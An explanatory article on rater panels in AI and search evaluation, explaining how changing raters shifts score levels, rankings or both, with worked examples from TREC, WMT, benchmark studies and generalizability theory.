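# Rater panels and model ratings: whether changing the raters changes scores, rankings or both

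## What is the difference between a model's score and its rank?

Developers, auditors and researchers often measure an AI model by asking a group of people, called a panel, to rate its answers. The raters mark each answer safe or unsafe, or give it points for helpfulness or accuracy, and their combined judgments become the model's score. The level is the absolute value of the score, for example 12% of answers rated unsafe. The ranking is the order of the models by score, whatever the levels are.

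A second panel will rarely give the same answers the same scores. It may be stricter, which lowers every model's score but leaves the ranking unchanged. Or it may object to something that only some models do, which can change the ranking too. Anyone who uses the scores needs to know which has happened, because some decisions depend only on the ranking and others depend on the scores themselves.

### How a panel produces a score

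For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) and their collaborators wrote 175 prompts that might draw out answers harmful to disabled people. They put each prompt to three models (Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4), which gave 525 outputs. Two human raters from a pool of four labelled each output harmful or safe without knowing which model had written it, and a fifth person settled the 143 disagreements. A model's score was the percentage of its outputs whose final label was "harmful".

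Other panels use more raters per output, or a points scale instead of a yes-or-no label, and then combine the ratings by average or majority vote. The rule for combining ratings matters as much as the choice of raters. If one rater in three calls an output unsafe, a majority vote counts it as safe, while an average counts it as one-third unsafe.

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) show that the rule for combining judges' ratings can change both scores and rankings. They used three AI judges, which are language models that rate other models' outputs, to grade 1,602 pieces of scientific work by nine models. When two of the three judges had to call a piece fully successful, 40.1% passed. When all three had to, 19.2% did. The order of the two strongest models also changed. claude-opus-5 led gpt-5.6-sol by 75% to 71% on majority votes but trailed it by 23% to 56% on unanimous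 ones. The strictest judge was gpt-5.6-sol itself, and under the unanimous rule no piece could pass without its approval.

### Three panels and three models

Suppose three panels rate the same answers from models A, B and C, and there are enough answers that chance has no effect on the results. The invented figures below give the percentage of each model's answers that each panel rated unsafe.

| Panel | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ranking, safest first |
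|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 9 | 15 | A, B, C |
| Y | 12 | 18 | 27 | A, B, C |
| Z | 10 | 8 | 20 | B, A, C |

Panels X and Y rank the models in the same order but give each model a different score. Panel Z's scores are closer to X's than Y's are, but Z swaps A and B, so panels can give similar scores and still rank the models differently.

The usual measure of how well two rankings agree is Kendall's tau. To compute it, take every possible pair of models and check whether both panels put the pair in the same order. Then subtract the number of reversed pairs from the number of matching pairs and divide by the total:

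$$\tau = \frac{\text{matching pairs} - \text{reversed pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Three models make three pairs. Panels X and Z agree that A and B are both safer than C but disagree about which of A and B is safer, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. Panels X and Y agree on all three pairs, so their tau is 3/3, or 1. A completely reversed order would give −1.

Tau gives every pair equal weight, so it can hide the one reversal a reader cares about. Nine models make 36 pairs. If two panels disagree only about the order of two neighbouring models, tau is 34/36, or about 0.94, whether those models are in the first two places or the last two. Something similar happened in *K-Bench*, where three judges ranked nine models. Their rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a Kendall's W of 0.955 (a related coefficient that runs from 0 to 1 and compares several rankings at once), but two judges put claude-opus-5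 first and the other put gpt-5.6-sol first.

### Order, differences, ratios and levels

A change of panel can preserve the order of the models, the differences between their scores, the ratios between their scores, the scores themselves, or none of these.

Panel Y ranks the models in the same order as panel X, but the levels, differences and ratios all change. The gap between A and C is 11 points with X and 15 with Y. Model C's unsafe rate is 3.75 times A's with X and 2.25 times with Y. A panel that added eight points to each of X's figures, giving 12, 17 and 23, would keep every difference, but C's rate would be only about 1.9 times A's. A panel that tripled X's figures, to 12, 27 and 45, would keep every ratio but widen the gap between A and C from 11 points to 33. Unless the models are tied, a panel that keeps both the differences and the ratios must also keep the levels, because only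 one pair of numbers has a given difference and a given ratio.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the standard vocabulary of measurement theory to AI scores. The theory classifies a scale by which changes to its numbers preserve their meaning. On an ordinal scale, only order carries meaning, so any strictly increasing transformation preserves it. On an interval scale, comparisons between gaps also carry meaning, and they still hold if one multiplies by a positive constant and adds another constant. The change from panel X to panel Y is increasing (4 becomes 12, 9 becomes 18, 15 becomes 27), but no single multiplication and addition produces all three figures. The scores therefore work only as an ordinal scale between X and Y, and not even as that between X and Z, where the order changes.

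Kim and colleagues report harm rates for the 382 outputs on which both raters agreed and for all 525 outputs after a fifth person had settled the disputes. The rates for Llama, Grok and Phi were 25.8%, 17.1% and 10.1% on the smaller set, and 32.0%, 22.9% and 16.0% on the full one. Every rate rose by about six points, but the order stayed the same. The gap between Llama and Phi barely changed, from 15.7 points to 16.0, while the ratio between them fell from 2.6 to 2.0. A new panel would be a stronger test, because the same raters judged both sets and the smaller set leaves out the disputed outputs. Still, the same study can support the claim that Llama is twice as harmful as Phi or that it is about two and a half times as harmful, depending on which set is used.

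### Which decisions need which

Choosing the safer of two models requires only their order. All three panels in the table put A and C in the same order, so their disagreement about A and B doesn't affect a choice between A and C. To estimate how many unsafe answers a switch would prevent, one needs the difference between the models' scores. Switching from B to A would prevent 5 unsafe answers in every 100 according to panel X and 6 according to panel Y, but would add 2 according to panel Z.

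Claims such as "twice as unsafe" and percentage reductions depend on the ratio between scores. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. Another panel could agree that the new model is better but find a different percentage reduction. In the table, replacing C with A cuts unsafe answers by 73% when panel X rates them, 56% with panel Y and 50% with panel Z.

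A release threshold or a published harm rate depends on models' scores, not only their ranks. If no more than 10% of a model's answers may be unsafe, A and B pass under panel X's ratings, but no model passes under panel Y's, even though both panels rank the models identically. The judges in *K-Bench* differed in the same way. Their instructions defined 8 points out of 10 as work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. Two of the judges scored two models above 8, while the strictest scored none above it. Brueckner and colleagues conclude that the general ordering is reproducible, but that the level of the scores depends on the instrument used.

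AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, mixes these requirements in its grades, which are meant to help with decisions such as whether to release or buy a system. A set of AI models labels the answers. MLCommons tuned these AI raters on a training set in which three human raters labelled each response and a majority vote decided the label. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that violate the benchmark's standard. Four of the five grades depend on the ratio of that score to a reference system's score. For instance, a model with at least three times the reference's rate is graded "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", requires an absolute rate of 0.1% or less.

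*AILuminate* (2025) acknowledges that the automatic raters probably report too many violations, but argues that this affects the grades much less than the scores because the reference system's score has the same bias. The bias cancels out completely only if it multiplies both scores by the same factor. If model A in the invented table is the reference system, model C is graded "Poor" with panel X, at 3.75 times the reference score, and "Fair" with panel Y, at 2.25 times. Comparison with the reference doesn't protect the "Excellent" grade from the bias. On the official test of 12,000 prompts, 13 false alarms would deny a flawless model that grade.

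Statisticians defining reliability similarly distinguish relative error, which matters for comparing two things with each other, from absolute error, which matters for comparing one thing with a fixed threshold (Jorgensen and Jak, 2026, *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs*). A panel can have little relative error and a lot of absolute error. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, compares its AI judge's grades with human grades and reports both the correlation and the size of the deviations. It reports both because a judge that is too strict by a constant amount can correlate closely with human graders while giving much lower grades. *BenGER* also tests agreement on pass or fail separately.

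### Severity, and objections to particular models

Raters differ in how harsh they are overall, which is called severity (the opposite is leniency). They also differ in which models they favor or penalize, which is called rater-by-model interaction. For example, a rater who dislikes long answers will mark down wordy models but not terse ones.

Raters differed widely in both their severity and their ordering of the models in *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026). Three fluent Bangla speakers rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models had summed up the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis. The raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, a range of about a point and a half, while the best and worst models' averages over the panel were only 0.34 points apart. The differences in severity would not have affected the ranking if the raters had agreed about the models, but Kendall's tau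 between pairs of raters was only −0.36, 0.00 and 0.07. They disagreed partly because one rater gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another showed no clear preference for length. Leaving out one rater changed the top model in two of the three cases, and Claude-3-Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another.

These ratings came from a crossed design, in which the same raters rate every model. In a nested design, different raters rate different models, so differences in severity alone can change the models' order. Suppose that panel X rates only model C and finds 15% of its answers unsafe, while panel Y rates only model B and finds 18% unsafe. B looks worse than C, even though either panel would have found B safer if it had rated both models. Jorgensen and Jak make the same point about teachers who rate their own schools. If every teacher rated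 every school, a harsh teacher would lower all the schools' scores without changing their order. When teachers rate only their own school, nobody can tell a harsh teacher from one with a particular grievance against that school.

Which panel is right depends on the target population, the people whose judgment the score should represent. Kim and colleagues chose raters with experience of disability because they were studying harm to disabled people. A panel drawn from the general public would have answered a different question. In the table, if only panel Z's members resemble the target population, then Z is the panel to trust, even though both other panels disagree with it.

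The target population also affects how much we can conclude from a set of ratings. Sadab and Sakhawat compared their eight models in pairs, for a total of 28 comparisons. Nineteen of the differences are statistically significant if the three raters are the only people of interest, but none is if the raters are a sample of the many people who might have done the rating.

### Agreement on single outputs

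Studies of rating panels commonly report how often raters agree about individual outputs. This doesn't show whether they agree on the ranking of models, because either kind of agreement can be high while the other is low.

The raters in *DisaBench* agreed poorly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement, averaged 0.31, and 27% of the outputs were in dispute. But settling the disputes did not change the ranking of the three models. Each model's score combines many outputs, and disagreements that affect all the models about equally mostly cancel out when the models are compared.

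Conversely, two panels can agree on almost every answer and still rank two models differently. Suppose both panels rate the same 100 answers from model A and 100 from model B. The first panel labels 5 of A's answers and 7 of B's unsafe. The second panel gives the same labels, except that it also labels 4 more of A's answers unsafe, which makes 9 for A and 7 for B. The panels agree on 196 of 200 answers, with a kappa of about 0.85, but they disagree about which model is safer because all 4 disagreements are about A's answers.

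In pairwise judging, where a judge picks the better of two texts, it also matters which pairs the judge and humans disagree on. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all matched the human choice exactly 60% of the time. Some made their errors evenly across all pairs, and others made them mostly on pairs of very unequal quality. The second group recovered the true ranking much less well, because preferring a poor text to an excellent one distorts a ranking much more than reversing two nearly equal texts.

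Some recent work on AI judges therefore measures scores and rankings separately. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a comparison of 48 AI-judge set-ups in which the quality of single verdicts could differ from the quality of the resulting ranking. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how novel models' outputs are, removes judges from its panel and checks whether the remaining judges agree with one another and whether the models keep their places. Its criterion for a stable ranking, set in advance, is a correlation of at least 0.9 between a single judge's ranking and the ranking the other judges give.

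## Where does the belief that rankings survive a change of raters come from?

The belief comes from research on search engines. Researchers compare search systems using a test collection, made up of a fixed set of documents, a set of requests for information (called topics) and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Every system ranks the documents for every topic and scores well if it puts relevant ones near the top. Assessors, who judge relevance, do the job that raters do for AI models.

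In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* (IR is information retrieval, the study of search), Voorhees argues that test collections exist to compare systems, so disagreement about relevance matters only if it changes the comparison. Voorhees was replying to critics of this method, who say that people disagree too much about relevance for their judgments to support an evaluation. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies, from 1968 and 1992, in which assessors often disagreed but the systems kept their order.

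### Voorhees's experiment

The best-known evidence comes from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). TREC's document collections are too large for anyone to read in full, so NIST pools the documents that each system ranks highest, typically the top 100. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. One assessor judges the pool for each topic, so the ranking of systems could depend on who that assessor is.

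Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested this in a conference paper, Voorhees (1998), and a journal article, Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. For each of 48 topics from TREC-4, held in 1995, two further assessors judged a sample of documents. Each sample had up to 200 documents that the original assessor had called relevant and 200 that they had called irrelevant. Fourteen people took part, and some judged more topics than others, according to NIST's *Experiment 1*, a slide about the study.

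The assessors disagreed a great deal. Voorhees measured their agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. Overlap between pairs of assessors was only 0.42 to 0.49. For example, if two assessors each call 100 documents relevant and have 60 of them in common, their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43.

Voorhees then built alternative sets of judgments by choosing one of the three assessors for each topic. With 48 topics there are 3<sup>48</sup> ways to do this, or about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup>, so she drew a random sample of 100,000. She also made a set that counted a document as relevant if any assessor had said so, and another that counted it only if all three had.

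She rescored every system on these sets, mainly by mean average precision. For each relevant document in a system's list for a topic, this measure takes the share of documents up to and including that one that are relevant. The average of those shares is the system's average precision for the topic, and the mean over all topics is its score. If the only relevant documents are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. If another assessor rejects the document in first place, the average precision falls to 0.25.

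The systems' scores changed with the judgments, but their order hardly did. The mean Kendall's tau between rankings from different judgment sets was 0.938, according to NIST's results slide *Consistency*, which means that about 3 in 100 pairs of systems are ordered differently. Voorhees found similar results with other topic sets, measures and groups of assessors, and when she replaced one person's judgments with a group's. She concluded that a system's absolute score has little meaning but comparisons between systems are stable.

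The sets compared to get the 0.938 figure are not fully independent. Two sets drawn at random will use the same assessor for about 16 of the 48 topics, so their judgments on those topics will be identical. Parry and colleagues' later experiment suggests that this overlap raises tau only slightly. They got 0.897 when the alternative sets could include the original assessors' judgments and 0.879 when they used only new ones.

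### From documents to answers

In 1999, TREC-8 added a competition for question-answering systems. Voorhees and Tice, in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, found that assessors legitimately disagreed about whether a response answered the question, but again this made little difference to the ranking. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a mean tau of 0.963 between rankings from 1,000 judgment sets that each used one assessor per question. On average, about 15 of roughly 820 pairs of systems changed order. Against a final set of judgments that settled the assessors' disagreements, the mean tau was 0.956, or about 18 pairs. One assessor per question would therefore have ranked the systems almost as well as the adjudicated judgments did.

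Rankings were less stable when assessors had more freedom to decide what a good answer was. At TREC 2003, systems answered definition questions such as "What is a golden parachute?" The assessor listed the facts that a good definition should contain, marked some as essential, and then checked each response for the listed facts. Two assessors could therefore disagree about both the standard and whether a response met it. Voorhees reports in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, a review of TREC's methods, that tau between the rankings from different assessors was 0.848 for these questions. For questions with short factual answers, tau stayed above 0.9, even though assessors disagreed on half of the responses that at least one of them had not marked wrong.

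### Why the order held

Averaging over many topics removes much of the effect of disagreements between assessors. Suppose a change of assessor typically moves the gap between two systems by 0.10 on a single topic, sometimes in favor of one system and sometimes the other. If these shifts are independent, the typical shift in the average over 48 topics is 0.10/√48, or about 0.014. A system that leads by 0.05 on average would usually still lead after the change.

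The calculation fails if an assessor favors the same system across topics, because adding topics won't average that preference away. Voorhees's method also made such a preference hard to see. Each of her judgment sets mixed several people's opinions, so one assessor's preference could affect only some of the topics.

It also helped that TREC used a crossed design, in which the same assessors judged the same topics for every system. Voorhees points out that the choice of topic affects a score more than the choice of system does, so comparing systems on different topics could easily give the wrong result.

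Search systems in a comparison share the same assessors and choose from the same documents. If five systems return a news article and an assessor rejects it, all five lose credit. An unusual judgment therefore changes the systems' order only to the extent that they ranked the article differently.

Finally, the systems at TREC differed widely in quality, and a small shift in scores cannot reverse a large gap. The size of the gap also matters for another source of error, the choice of topics. Voorhees found that, for the definition questions, two systems' scores had to differ by more than 0.1 before the chance that another sample of questions would reverse their order fell below 5%.

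### Later tests with search systems

Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on a collection from TREC 2019, using modern systems based on neural networks. Eight researchers in the field rejudged passages for 43 topics, with two new assessors per topic. They used four grades of relevance, while Voorhees's assessors used two. The topics were also vaguer, because they were real search queries with no description of what the user wanted. For "is cdg airport in main paris", one assessor gave credit to passages that only said the airport was near Paris, while the other wanted travel details.

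Agreement on the four grades was very low, with an overlap of 0.15 in the study's summary, but the ranking stayed close to the original, with the tau of 0.879 or 0.897 mentioned above. Most systems scored lower with the new judgments. Systems that used large language models, or had learned from their output, moved most in rank, while older systems that match keywords barely moved. Some pairs of systems often changed order even though their scores were far apart.

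Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same collection have fitted newer systems to the opinions of its original assessors. Developers pick methods that do well on the collection, then train new systems to imitate the winners. If so, changing the assessors removes an advantage that only some systems had. The experiment doesn't establish this as the cause, but it shows that tau can be high despite large changes for one type of system.

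Voorhees found a more extreme example when she replaced the TREC-8 assessors with a large language model. Tau between the old and new rankings was 0.880, similar to the figures for new human assessors, but one of the 129 systems fell 74 places. The large changes in rank were among "manual" entries, in which a person had helped with the search.

*Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with far fewer topics. The competing systems used English requests to search news in Chinese, Persian and Russian. A second assessor relabelled the documents for 12 topics in Chinese and 8 each in Persian and Russian. The labels differed sharply in places. In Persian, the official assessors found 90 documents valuable enough to earn a system points and the second assessor found 47, but only 11 documents were on both lists. In Chinese, the official assessors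 gave 338 documents the top grade, and the second assessor gave that grade to 20 of them.

The rankings agreed less closely for some languages and measures than for others, as one would expect with so few topics. In the calculation above, the typical shift of 0.014 over 48 topics becomes 0.035 over 8, which is enough to reverse many more pairs.

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, tested whether assessors' expertise matters by comparing three groups: task experts who had written the topics, task experts who had not, and people who were neither experts nor topic writers. Agreement between the groups was low, and the differences in systems' scores and rankings were small but consistent. The consistency is worrying because it suggests that the groups wanted somewhat different things from a search, and averaging doesn't remove that kind of difference.

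### Professional translators and crowd workers

The clearest counterexample comes from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) reassessed entries from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, using 1,418 English-to-German segments and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments. They compared ten sets of translations for each language pair. People produced three of the English-to-German sets and two of the Chinese-to-English sets, and machines produced the rest.

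Crowd workers rated each segment from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Six professional translators per language pair rated the same segments on the same scale. Each segment received one rating from the crowd and three from the professionals. Six other professionals marked the errors they found, up to five per segment. The penalty was usually 5 points for a major error and 1 point for a minor one. In both professional groups, each translator rated all ten versions of the documents assigned to them.

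The published ranks give these values of Kendall's tau:

| Panels compared | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers and professionals, same 0–6 scale | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Two groups of professionals, different methods | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The two groups of professionals agreed almost completely on the order, even though they shared no members and used different methods. This fits Voorhees's results. Replacing professionals with crowd workers made a modest difference for German and a very large one for Chinese.

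The professionals' severity doesn't explain why their ranking was similar to the crowd's in one language pair and very different in the other, because they were about equally severe in both. Their scores averaged about 4.0 for both German and Chinese, compared with the crowd's averages of about 5.1 and 5.0.

The size of the gaps explains part of it. In the professionals' ratings, the best and worst German translations were 1.84 points apart, and the best and worst Chinese ones only 0.45. The eight machine systems for Chinese were within 0.14 points of one another, so chance alone could have reordered several of them, especially with one crowd rating per segment.

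But the crowd also missed a larger difference. The professionals ranked both human translations from Chinese above every machine, the lower of the two by 0.26 points. The crowd ranked that translation seventh and a machine first. For German, Freitag and colleagues included a human translation whose writers had paraphrased as much as possible. The professionals ranked it above every machine, while the crowd ranked it fifth, below two machines. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. Earlier research they cite also found that crowd workers accept subtle errors more readily than professionals do.

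WMT's own ranking differed even more from the professionals', placing the same human translation from Chinese last of the nine entries it scored. But the two rankings differed in more than their raters. WMT used a scale from 0 to 100, and for Chinese its crowd workers compared each translation with a human-written reference instead of the original text. WMT also rated different systems on different documents, so it lacked one of the protections that TREC had.

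The ranking for Chinese depended on how WMT processed the ratings. On the raw ratings, DeepMind's system came first and VolcTrans fifth. After WMT adjusted for each rater's average and spread, VolcTrans came first and DeepMind sixth. Because of this, translation researchers have since looked closely at how to assign raters to systems.

Voorhees's main experiment replaced trained assessors with others doing the same job under the same instructions. Freitag and colleagues' two professional panels differed in a similar way, and the ranking survived there too. But the crowd workers in Freitag and colleagues' study differed from the professionals in what they could notice and what they liked, and those differences affected the ratings of some translations more than others.

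Whether rankings survive a change of raters also depends on what is being rated. A search assessor's verdict on a document applies to every system that returns it. But each translation system writes its own text, so a rater's dislike of free translation lowers the scores of only the systems that translate freely. The same applies to AI models that answer questions, because each one writes its own answers.

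## Why can every score shift while the order stays the same?

In the translation study, professionals scored both language pairs about a point lower than crowd workers did, yet the ranking changed far more for one pair than for the other. To explain results like this, statisticians treat a rater's score for a model as a sum of five parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{overall mean} + \text{model effect} + \text{rater severity} + \text{rater-by-model interaction} + \text{noise}$$

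The overall mean is the average over all models and raters. The model effect is how far raters in general place a model above or below that mean. Severity and interaction mean the same as before, but are now amounts added to a score. A harsh rater's severity is negative if high scores are good, and positive if the score is a percentage of unsafe answers. Noise is whatever would differ if the rater repeated the same job, such as a lapse of attention. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* uses the same five terms for doctors' treatment decisions, with patients in place of models.

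### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose raters give models 1 to 5 points and the overall mean is 3.5. Model A's effect is +0.3 and model B's is −0.1. Ignoring interaction and noise for now, a harsh rater with a severity of −0.6 gives A 3.2 points and B 2.8. A lenient rater with a severity of +0.4 gives them 4.2 and 3.8. The raters are one point apart on each model, but both put A ahead by 0.4.

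Subtracting one score from the other shows why. Write X for a score, a for a model effect, i for interaction and e for noise, with r standing for the rater:

$$X_{Ar} - X_{Br} = (a_A - a_B) + (i_{Ar} - i_{Br}) + (e_{Ar} - e_{Br})$$

Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the overall mean and the rater's severity, because both have the same value in each score. The interaction remains because its value differs between the models. If the harsh rater also takes off half a point for A's long answers, A drops to 2.7 and scores below B. The same subtraction works for a panel's average scores, as long as every member rates both models.

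The same split applies to the invented panels X, Y and Z from earlier. The table below shows how many percentage points each model's unsafe rate rises or falls when Y or Z replaces X. For each replacement, the average change across models is the difference in severity, and the rest is interaction.

| Change of panel | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average change | Remainder for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
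| X to Y | +8 | +9 | +12 | +9.7 | −1.7, −0.7, +2.3 |
| X to Z | +6 | −1 | +5 | +3.3 | +2.7, −4.3, +1.7 |

Y is much harsher than X, but its remainders are small and widen the gaps between the models. Z is only a little harsher, but its remainders raise B seven points relative to A, which is more than A's lead of five. Interaction therefore reverses two models only when it raises the lower one relative to the higher one by more than the gap between them. Some interaction, like Y's, doesn't change the order. A panel that uses more of the scale widens every gap, and the additive model counts that widening as interaction.

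In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 AI models with various prompts and scoring rules to make 880 automated raters, which scored 189 interviews for symptoms of depression. A score of 10 or more flagged the person for further assessment. Typical raters built on two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally good at ranking people who had depression according to a standard questionnaire above people who did not. But they differed in severity, and the Qwen rater would flag 24 out of every 100 people while the Mistral rater would flag 80. Lin compares such a rater to a bathroom scale with its zero in the wrong place.

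Lin then had each rater select the same number of people, those it scored highest. Neither a rater's severity nor a stretched scale can change who is on such a list. Even so, pairs of raters with acceptable accuracy disagreed on an average of 18% of the participants. This disagreement comes from raters ordering people differently, so correcting the zero point of their scales cannot remove it.

### Measuring each source of variation

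Generalizability theory is the branch of measurement theory that splits the variation in scores by source. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, according to *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003). *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for the testing field, describes it as one of three prominent theories of reliability. Classical test theory, an older approach, splits a score into a true score and a single error term. Generalizability theory splits the error further, so an analyst can see how much comes from raters' severity and how much from their disagreements about particular models.

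The theory measures each source by its variance, which is the average squared size of its effects. If raters' severities are typically 0.3 points away from the mean, the variance for severity is 0.3², or 0.09. To estimate the variances, a researcher uses a crossed design, in which several raters each rate the same set of models. The differences between the models' averages give the variance for models, after a correction for error, and the differences between the raters' averages give the variance for severity. The remaining variance comes from interaction and noise. If each rater scores each model only once, analysts can't separate these two, so they report one figure for both.

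A panel's score is an average over its raters, and averaging over n independent raters divides the variance of the raters' effects by n. Relative error variance contains only interaction and noise, while absolute error variance contains severity as well. Each has a matching reliability coefficient between 0 and 1:

$$\text{reliability for comparisons} = \frac{V_{\text{models}}}{V_{\text{models}} + V_{\text{interaction and noise}}/n}$$

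$$\text{reliability for levels} = \frac{V_{\text{models}}}{V_{\text{models}} + V_{\text{severity}}/n + V_{\text{interaction and noise}}/n}$$

Brennan calls the first the generalizability coefficient and the second the index of dependability. The second can never be higher than the first, because its denominator has an extra term.

### An example with four raters

In a hypothetical example, four raters each rate every model on a 5-point scale. The variances are 0.04 for models, 0.09 for rater severity, and 0.02 for interaction and noise, so models typically differ from the average by 0.2 points and raters by 0.3.

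| Source | Variance with one rater | Variance with four raters |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Severity | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| Interaction and noise | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Reliability for comparisons is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.005), or 0.89. Reliability for levels is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.005), or 0.59. The same ratings from the same four people therefore work well for comparing the models but poorly for measuring how good each model is. The panel would need 22 raters to make the levels as reliable as the comparisons are with four.

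In a nested design, where each model has its own four raters, severity no longer cancels when models are compared, so its 0.0225 is added to the relative error too. Changing only who rates what therefore lowers the reliability of comparisons to 0.59, the same as for levels, unless a statistical adjustment can remove some of the difference between the rater groups.

Using the same raters for both models can have a large effect on rankings. Suppose that model A is truly 0.2 points better than model B and that errors follow a normal distribution. B would come out ahead about 2% of the time if the same four raters scored both models, but about 20% of the time if each model had four different raters.

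The coefficients also depend on how different the models are. If the variance between models were 0.01 instead of 0.04, reliability for comparisons with four shared raters would drop from 0.89 to 0.67, even though the raters were just as careful and severe as before. A coefficient of 0.89 from a test of very unequal models is therefore a poor guide to how well the panel would separate two similar ones, so Brennan advises researchers to report the error variances alongside the coefficients.

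Like a severe rater, a hard prompt lowers every model's score. The effect cancels out when comparing models that all answered the prompt, but it still changes their score levels. In Talbot's *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017), three raters scored science and mathematics teachers' written answers to five classroom scenarios. On one of the two qualities measured, reliability was 0.48 for comparing teachers and 0.30 for score levels. Differences in rater severity made up only about 2% of the variance of a single rating, while differences in scenario difficulty made up about 42%. A large gap between the two coefficients therefore doesn't prove that the raters differ in severity. Checking that requires the separate variances.

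### Consistency and absolute agreement

Many studies of raters instead report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. Its two versions match the two coefficients above. The consistency version leaves out severity, and the absolute-agreement version includes it. Either can describe a single rater or the average of a panel.

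The panel of four has a consistency of 0.89 and an absolute agreement of 0.59, compared with 0.67 and 0.27 for a single member. A researcher could truthfully report any of these four numbers as "the ICC".

It isn't easy to tell from the label which version a paper has used. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, match up two common naming systems. For single ratings, the absolute-agreement version is called ICC(A,1) in one system and ICC(2,1) in the other, while the consistency version is called ICC(C,1) or ICC(3,1). They recommend reporting both versions whenever the two differ, because a consistency figure well above the agreement figure is evidence of systematic differences between raters.

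Consistency is enough for picking the safer of two models, but applying a release threshold requires absolute agreement. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that Cronbach's alpha, another popular measure of reliability, assesses only consistency.

A study that reports only consistency, or only a correlation, can hide large differences in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 AI judges with human markers on essays scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with the human scores all fell in a narrow range, between 0.47 and 0.56. But on average, the most lenient judge scored essays 30 points above the human markers, and the harshest scored them 189 points below. With a fixed pass mark, the choice of judge could decide whether a student passes.

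Reporting only absolute agreement also misleads, because a reader who saw only the 0.59 for the panel of four might reject that panel even though it ranks models well.

Sadab and Sakhawat initially described correlations of about 0.17 between their three raters' emoji ratings as low but positive agreement. They then recalculated agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and counts differences in severity as disagreement. For one pair of raters with a correlation of 0.166, alpha was −0.109, slightly worse than chance.

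### Variance in published ratings

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, applied this analysis to a panel of seven AI models from different companies. The models were the raters here, and the things they rated were 1,946 transcripts of calls in which company managers answered analysts' questions. Every rater scored every transcript for qualities such as sentiment, uncertainty and integrity, 13 measures in all. (Two raters gave almost every company a political risk of exactly zero, so Boustanifar and Mansouri left them out for that measure. A rater that harsh has no ranking to offer, which is a limit of the additive model: it assumes that there is always room on the scale.)

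On average, the variance of a single score split almost evenly. Differences between transcripts made up 34.4%, differences in the raters' general level 33.4%, and interaction and noise 32.2%. Only about a third of the variation thus reflected anything on which the raters agreed. Averaging over the seven raters helped comparisons more than levels:

| Measure | Reliability for comparisons | Reliability for levels |
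|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Integrity | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The panel ranks the transcripts by uncertainty quite reliably, but another set of AI raters could score them all noticeably higher or lower. The seven-rater average met the common reliability standard of 0.80 for comparing transcripts on ten measures, but for absolute scores on only five.

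One of the 13 measures shows how errors that shift every score differ from errors that change the order. The AI raters had to count specific details in a transcript, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the number of words. Their median counts ranged from 12 to 100 details per transcript, but the raters agreed moderately about which transcripts had more. Their word totals were worse, with some raters at about a tenth of the true figure and others at more than double it, and the errors varied from one transcript to the next. A rater whose total was always a tenth of the true figure would have multiplied every score by ten without changing the order, but the varying errors did change it. When Boustanifar and Mansouri used the true word counts instead, the average rank correlation between raters rose from 0.23 to 0.47.

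Human panels can have the opposite problem, with reliable differences in severity but hardly any agreement about the order. In the emoji study, differences in severity between the three raters accounted for 22.1% of the variation in ratings, while differences between the eight AI models accounted for 0.7%. The interaction damaged the ranking. Its mean square, a measure of how much variation a source produces, was 20.25, against 11.85 for the models. Sadab and Sakhawat put the reliability of the ranking at 0.336.

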